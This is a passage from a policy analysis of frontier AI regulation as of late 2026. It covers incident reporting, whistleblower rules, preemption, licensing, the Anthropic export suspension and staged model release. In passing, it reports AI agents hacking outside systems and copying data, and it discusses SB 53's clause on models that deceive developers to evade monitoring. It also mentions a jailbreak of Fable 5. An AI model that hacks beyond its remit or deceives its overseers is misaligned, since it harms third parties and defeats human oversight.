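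The companies' answers to the 2024 survey remain confidential because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the survey changed any decision. The revocation did not repeal the Act, so a later president could try the same approach as long as Congress keeps the necessary powers in force.

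The reporting duty is close to what Anderljung and colleagues recommended, but there is little sign that the order's drafters took it from them. Unlike the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the reporting duty shares no distinctive wording with the paper. The paper's short passage on visibility doesn't list what companies should report or mention the Defense Production Act. The general idea was also older, as Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had argued in 2021 that governments should monitor AI development, two years before they helped write the evaluation paper.

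### Reporting duties in December 2026

The federal government has not replaced the revoked duty. Order 14409 gives companies a voluntary way to share models with officials. The binding duties now come from the EU and the states.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. Companies that have signed the code of practice also report each model's risks and safeguards, normally before release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

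The rules on incidents differ in their deadlines and in what counts as an incident.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay. The code sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
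| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

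Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Two days is little time to establish whether and how a model contributed to an incident such as a power cut. The EU code therefore accepts a basic first report, which the company updates as it learns more. A short deadline for that report is useful if other companies run similar models and could have the same problem the next day.

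Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model could therefore break into another company's network and copy its data without the model's developer having to tell the state.

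SB 53 has one important exception to this focus on physical harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is close to the kind of warning to regulators that the evaluation paper proposed, but it leaves out alarming results from such tests.

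SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if it hurt nobody. That definition might have covered the OpenAI incident, depending on how serious the resulting risk was. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

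The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, which leaves out most near misses. Brundage and colleagues' 2020 definition included behaviour that could cause harm. Near misses are useful to study because they are more common than disasters and less harmful. But a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. A narrower duty could cover only a few named kinds, such as a model getting out of its test environment. Incident reporting is graded binding but partial in both the EU and California, because their laws cover less than the 2020 definition.

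SB 53 goes further on models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Officials can therefore receive information about models the public has never seen, which was one of the main reasons for wanting visibility.

The four papers were probably not the immediate source of these provisions. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* and attributed them to recommendations from an expert working group that Newsom had convened. The group may have drawn on the papers, but its own report is a much more direct explanation for what legislators did.

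The public can't yet judge how well the reporting works. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The Commission has no general duty to publish the reports it receives. For now, outsiders learn about incidents mainly from company announcements and journalists.

### Protection for whistleblowers

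Employees may know about a problem that their company has not reported. The malicious-use report and the frontier regulation paper favoured protecting people who speak up. A dispute at OpenAI in 2024 showed why this might be necessary. Journalists revealed that departing employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

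SB 53 protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

But few people qualify, because the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors do not qualify, and an engineer who works on training and notices that a colleague has altered a test result may not either. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. California's general whistleblower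 law still covers other employees, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude most staff from SB 53's whistleblower protections. Companies have a reasonable interest in keeping those secrets from competitors, and protecting more people means more of them can disclose secrets. But SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not leaks to the press, and a confidential report to the attorney general does not give competitors any information.

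Unlike California's law, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, so somebody who reports a dangerous but lawful practice has less protection than a covered employee in California.

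New York's legislators left special whistleblower protection out of the RAISE Act. Workers there rely on the state's general labour law, which covers former employees and many contractors, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. By its terms, that law covers more AI workers than California's SB 53 does. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or dangers. The grade for California and the EU is "binding" but "partial", because of who or what each law leaves out.

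### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override (preempt) the state reporting duties with a national law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding, both through an executive order.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

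The more serious threat to the state laws is a draft bill released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which place duties on developers. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

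Supporters of preemption are right that a single federal reporting duty would be simpler. A company with one incident may soon have to apply three definitions, meet three deadlines and write to three state offices. Federal officials are also better placed to deal with stolen weights or a foreign attack. But if Congress suspended the state laws before a federal duty was working, the United States would again have no mandatory reporting on frontier models.

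By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the differences between states to persist but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Until it does, California's decisions also matter outside the state, as Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of that report, had helped lead Newsom's working group, so the assessment comes partly from people close to the law's design.

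### Sharing between companies

Brundage and colleagues thought companies rarely shared incidents voluntarily because a company that reports its own failure bears all the embarrassment, while its competitors get most of the benefit. They proposed that a neutral organisation collect reports under non-disclosure agreements, remove the names and put the reports in a shared database, where researchers would look for patterns.

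The public half of this plan exists as the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI had begun by 2020 and a separate non-profit now runs. Its editors work largely from news stories, so it is useful for known failures, such as a chatbot's bad advice, but can't include failures that companies have kept private. In October 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme closer to the 2020 proposal, in which organisations submit incidents and receive anonymised reports from others.

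The leading developers share information through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025, the forum announced that its member companies had agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats to them and worrying capabilities. The grade is "voluntary". The forum does not publish most of what its members exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether companies share their most serious problems.

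The evaluation paper recognised that sharing test results can be dangerous. A model that is unusually good at hacking is probably good at other things, so competitors who hear a warning about it could realise that they have fallen behind and be tempted to cut corners. The paper suggested that companies share alignment problems promptly but say little about how they trained the model. Companies would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed a high threshold, and save the details until release.

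Antitrust law is another difficulty because it restricts agreements between competitors. In an appendix to the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues warned that American courts had consistently rejected safety as a defence for restricting competition. Their main example was a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that judges could not accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

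Some cooperation is still legal. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An exchange of incident reports that helps every company fix the same flaw has a good chance of being allowed. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it looks more like a limit on output, even if the companies' motive is safety.

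In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The 1978 case would make it hard for the companies to win by arguing that a slowdown is safer. But the subscribers must first show that there was an agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one.

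Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Companies were already exchanging information about flaws through the Frontier Model Forum without a waiver, but they would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing on a joint pause.

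Congress has granted a similar antitrust exemption before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats and defences with each other, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would extend the Act through the 2035 fiscal year, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The Act could cover a warning that hackers were trying to steal model weights, but it would be much less help to a company that wanted to tell its rivals that a training method had produced a deceptive model.

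In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the business group opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies about sharing incidents and test results. It would be less useful for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers can sue regardless of what regulators advise.

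## Licensing and enforcement

Companies now have to report some things to governments, but in most places they still decide for themselves when to release a model. In their July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues considered how governments could make them meet safety standards first. They described three approaches, from the mildest to the strictest, and thought governments might combine them:

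1. **Self-regulation and certification.** Companies follow agreed standards voluntarily, and industry bodies or other third parties assess whether they do.
2. **A supervisory authority.** The standards become law. A regulator can demand information, inspect sites, require audits, name offenders publicly and fine them. In the worst cases, it can shut a company out of the market.
3. **A licence.** A developer needs the government's permission to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one at all.

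The paper did not name an agency to do this. Its example of a very bad case was a company that ignored a regulator's explicit instructions and repeatedly released models that greatly helped cybercriminals, causing billions of dollars in damage.

A licence lets the government check that a company meets the rules before it acts, whereas a regulator can fine a company only after it has broken one. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met specified safety standards, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies often use new models internally first. A development licence could therefore require good security, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold certain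 dangerous germs and toxins.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and no adequate alternative. They were not quite consistent about the evidence required, asking in one place for evidence of a "sufficient chance" of such harm and in another for evidence of a "potential risk", which is easier to show. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risks justified, so a government that created no licence that year was acting in line with their advice.

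### What governments chose

Self-regulation is common, as the companies' safety policies show, but certification has barely begun. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how a company organises its work and doesn't show that its models are safe. The grade is voluntary for self-regulation and partial for certification.

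In the United States, Order 14110 required developers to report to the government but not to get a licence. Order 14409 moved further from licensing. Under section 3(c), in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) judged the final text more favourable to industry than the earlier draft.

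Section 3(c) only stops officials from using that part of the order as the legal basis for a licence. It doesn't take away powers that Congress has given them in other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government decided against legislation. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that Britain would "not rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet fully understand. Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. After winning the 2024 election, it used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, to commit to finding suitable legislation. Ministers postponed the bill during 2025. Testing in Britain was still voluntary in late 2026, so the grade for both supervision and licensing is "not taken up".

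The EU chose a supervisory authority. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself, or have independent experts do so, with access to the model and if necessary its source code;
- require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk;
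- restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled;
- fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading answers.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the code of practice, which gives companies a reason to sign it.

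Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the leading models of late 2026 were released too late to qualify for that extension. A first fine will probably take some time. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

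The two American state laws are much weaker.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Power to block or recall a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |

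SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that amount. The leading developers earn far more. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but this rule was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

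Supervision with fines is graded "binding" in the EU and "partial" in the two states. There is little reason to credit the frontier regulation paper for the EU's version, because the Commission had already proposed large fines in 2021, and EU competition and data-protection law already set fines as percentages of turnover. Anderljung and colleagues also took several of their examples from European financial regulation.

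### The argument about incumbents

In May 2023, Sam Altman recommended to the Senate that a new agency have the power to grant and revoke licences. That September, two senators who were at the hearing, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system for advanced general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues also quoted Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, in support of licensing, and cited an April 2023 survey in which 70% of Americans favoured government approval for certain AI systems.

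Opponents thought licences would protect the leading AI companies. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives who called for regulation stood to make money from a government-protected cartel. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, accused large companies of using fear of AI to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors.

The economic argument is that the fixed costs of licensing weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If the tests, lawyers and security needed for a licence cost $5 million, they add 1% to the cost of a $500 million training project but 50% to that of a $10 million one. The larger company can also hire people who know the regulator, and may help write the standards its competitors later have to meet.

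A high threshold deals with much of this. At the paper's example threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a training run would cost about $100 million, so a $5 million licence would add about 5%. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. But an exemption below the threshold doesn't help a young company trying to catch up with the leaders. It would need its first licence just as it started to compete with them, and would probably have less money to spare.

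Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a broader objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published four days after the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who had thanked him for his comments on a draft. Howard argued that developers cannot make a general-purpose model safe for every possible use, just as manufacturers cannot do so for computers or pens. He argued that requiring such safety would in practice keep the best models from the public, while governments and a few companies went on using them. He thought this concentration of power could be more dangerous than wide access.

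This is a good objection to a rule that requires a developer to prevent all misuse, but a weaker one to the paper's proposal, which would allow a model's release if safeguards reduced the risk enough. Howard's concern about power is harder to answer, because a licence for public release doesn't cover what the developer or a government does with the model privately. Part of the paper's case for a development licence was that it would cover private use.

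Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that licensing would work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that training costs were falling and that criminals and foreign governments would not apply for a licence. They thought governments would do better to strengthen defences against the harms. The frontier regulation paper also supported such defences, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. The choice between licensing and defences matters less if a licence only has to delay the spread of a dangerous ability while people prepare. A year's delay could be worth a lot, but only if defenders used it.

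Anderljung and colleagues conceded a good deal to these critics in the paper itself. They accepted that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator is competent, and wrote that its designers should actively work against this. They also warned that:

- early rules might become fixed before anybody understood the technology;
- rules might hold back research on safety, making the original problem worse;
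- a regulator with too little expertise might come to depend on the companies it oversees.

The paper's remedies included regular updates to the rules, independent experts, staff rotation and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies. These are sensible but unproven for AI. The concessions also help explain why the paper puts standards and reporting before licensing, since a government that starts with them will know more by the time it has to decide on licences.

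The companies' later behaviour counts against the claim that they wanted licences to keep out competitors. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed California's SB 1047 the year before, though it didn't require licences. Companies that expected to profit from strict rules would have fought harder for them. But a licence could still entrench a company that had lobbied against it, so this doesn't refute the economic argument.

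### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut off access to a model without an AI licensing law. Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from general release because of their hacking abilities. On 9 June it launched a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company, quoted by Freifeld (2026) in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it.

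Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any destination and to any foreign national anywhere. In his letter, he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He also threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Deliberately breaking American export law is a crime, which makes the threat less unusual than it sounds.

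The government's order covered only foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, although the Congressional Research Service later described the government as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everybody to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

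Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger was real. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also pointed out that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and argued that recalling a model over one narrow example would, if applied across the industry, stop nearly all new releases.

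A senior official gave Fox Business a different account, in which Anthropic's response to the government's concerns damaged trust and led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In this account, the company's conduct mattered as well as the jailbreak.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives sided with Anthropic in an open letter (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took useful tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. The letter is better evidence than Anthropic's own statement because many of the signatories worked elsewhere, but they too may not have seen everything the government had.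 Anthropic and the administration had been in a bitter dispute since early 2026 over military use of Anthropic's models, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether security was the only motive for the order.

The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reported that on 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and that on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them. In return, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

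The United States therefore had a licence requirement for two frontier models for 18 days, but it had little in common with the one Anderljung and colleagues had described.

| | Deployment licence in the 2023 paper | Commerce Department order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before wide release | Three days after public release |
| Test | A specified set of safety standards | No public standard; an official judgement about foreign military use |
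| Who is cut off | Everybody, until the developer qualifies | Foreign nationals by law, everybody in practice |
| How access begins or resumes | The developer shows that it meets the standards | The developer and the department negotiate |

The order is graded partial and reversed. Its source was export law, and nothing connects it to the paper.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. By mid-2026 the realistic alternative to licensing was case-by-case intervention, not the free market with which critics often compare it. Compared with such intervention, a licence with published standards and a right of appeal would give developers more certainty and make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked.

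The government also influenced a release without issuing an order. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he did not want the government "picking the customers". The episode partly supports the 2023 warnings about concentrated power. The critics had expected rules to favour the largest AI developers, whereas here officials helped decide which other companies could use the best model first.

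OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but a company in its position would have found it hard to refuse, because the government had just shown it could shut down a competitor's newest products in an evening.

### Bills to license or ban

Reports of AI agents hacking into outside systems, and public warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees, revived interest in legislation in September 2026. Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), they also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the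 commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps.

Under this plan, a company could release a model unless the government stepped in, which is closer to a supervisory authority than to a licence. Senior senators of both parties, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, supported the talks. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

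Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release and fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. The senators wrote in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to such calls by warning against smothering innovation, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

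Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes well beyond anything in the four papers. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Unlike licensing, a permanent ban gives developers no chance to eventually show that a model is safe enough. A ban makes sense if no safeguard could ever control such a system, but legislators would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill's wording would make some of today's AI illegal.

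Three more detailed proposals were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, with approval required before a developer could release an advanced model.
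- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

Of these, the MONITOR Act is closest to the licence in the frontier regulation paper. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. That is true of the government's influence over releases, but the bill would also turn informal requests to a few companies into a legal duty.

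The evidence for the paper's first condition, possible large-scale harm, is much stronger than it was in 2023. OpenAI has rated a released model's cyber capability as Critical. The second condition is harder to judge, because the United States has never tried ordinary federal supervision of these models and so can't show that it fails. Supporters of a licence can answer that waiting for such proof could do great harm. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic, a fine of a few hundred million dollars would neither repair the damage nor come close to matching it.

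Deployment and development licences remain "not taken up". In the new Congress, most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

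## Limits on publication and model release, and sharing of security flaws

As long as no government requires a licence, developers mostly decide for themselves how much of their work to publish and who may use it. In 2018 machine-learning researchers usually posted their results online, often with the source code. Brundage and colleagues thought this openness had clear benefits but also gave tools to criminals and hostile states. In the malicious-use report they suggested studying three alternatives:

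- **Risk assessment before publication.** Researchers would consider what might happen if a new capability became widely available, and then decide how much to publish.
- **Central access.** People would use a model on the provider's computers without getting a copy of it.
- **Sharing with trusted groups.** Only organisations that met certain conditions, such as good security or accepting inspections, would get the most hazardous results.

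A lab can share a result to different degrees, by describing it vaguely, publishing the code, or releasing a trained model with a tutorial. The less it shares, the more skill and computing power other people need to reproduce the result, which hinders honest researchers as well as criminals. Software that imitates a particular person's voice was one example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full, because fraudsters could use it.

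Brundage and colleagues also warned that companies could use concerns about misuse as an excuse for secrecy when "the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". They wanted anyone who restricted access to publicly explain why, so that others could judge the reasons.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried two of these ideas a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It released a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months, while four universities and research institutes studied the larger versions under special agreements.

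| Release in 2019 | Parameters | How credible readers found its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University, one of the partners. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

This is the best evidence that the malicious-use report affected a company's decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that Miles Brundage, the report's lead author, who by then worked at OpenAI, had been heavily involved. Brundage signed the announcement with Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the report. However, Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when the report came out, so they might have argued for the same policy without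 it.

Academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively, and many thought OpenAI was looking for publicity. Howard took the company's reasons more seriously but was undecided. He estimated that another organisation could build a similar model within months for about $100,000. A delay would give people time to prepare, as it does when somebody finds a flaw in ordinary software. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford its own model, while many of the people who might build defences could not.

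People outside OpenAI soon replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that one student decided not to publish his version, but another group published theirs. Vanya Cohen, a member of that group, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also saw little benefit in withholding GPT-2 but thought it set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the staged release "a useful experiment", but he was not a neutral judge because he had co-written the malicious-use report.

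Solaiman and colleagues found some online discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no clear case of large-scale misuse. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI could monitor public forums much more easily than intelligence agencies.

OpenAI had negotiated each agreement to share models with researchers separately, which took a lot of work, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. They also wanted AI labs to talk to each other before publishing, because OpenAI hadn't known how soon anyone else would release something similar.

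A staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased versions secure. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Impact statements at conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement about the research's possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements. They averaged 169 words, and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10% of all papers, and 25% of theoretical papers, in effect opted out, for instance by stating that the requirement did not apply. Authors, who wanted reviewers to accept their papers, tended to write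 more about benefits than harms.

Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics experts. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reported that reviewers referred 13. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven conditionally.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist. Authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. ICML, another leading conference, later introduced its own impact statements (Jessica 2024, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*).

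According to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors still have to complete the checklist but don't need a separate section on impacts. The conference's code of ethics goes further than the 2020 rule. Under it, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users, and anyone who exposes a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. Authors who violate the code can lose their publication.

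Neither the statements nor the checklist is the risk assessment that Brundage and colleagues described. Authors complete them after finishing the research, and often after posting it online, when it is too late to decide how much to reveal. The grade is voluntary, partial adoption. The malicious-use report is also an unlikely source for the statements, because in March 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed more directly that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the negative effects of their work.

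### Paid access and its motives

In 2018, companies were already selling central access to AI services such as image recognition over the internet, and Brundage and colleagues asked whether the same arrangement could improve security. A provider can forbid harmful uses and close the accounts of people who break the rules. It can also limit how fast anyone can use the model, which makes mass phishing harder.

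OpenAI chose this method for GPT-3 in June 2020. It gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of releasing the model. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, and another was safety. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, the company wrote that an API "feels inherently safer" because OpenAI could change or withdraw access if people found harmful uses.

An API serves both purposes, so a company's decision to use one doesn't show which purpose mattered more. The companies' motives are easier to judge from decisions that involved mainly one purpose.

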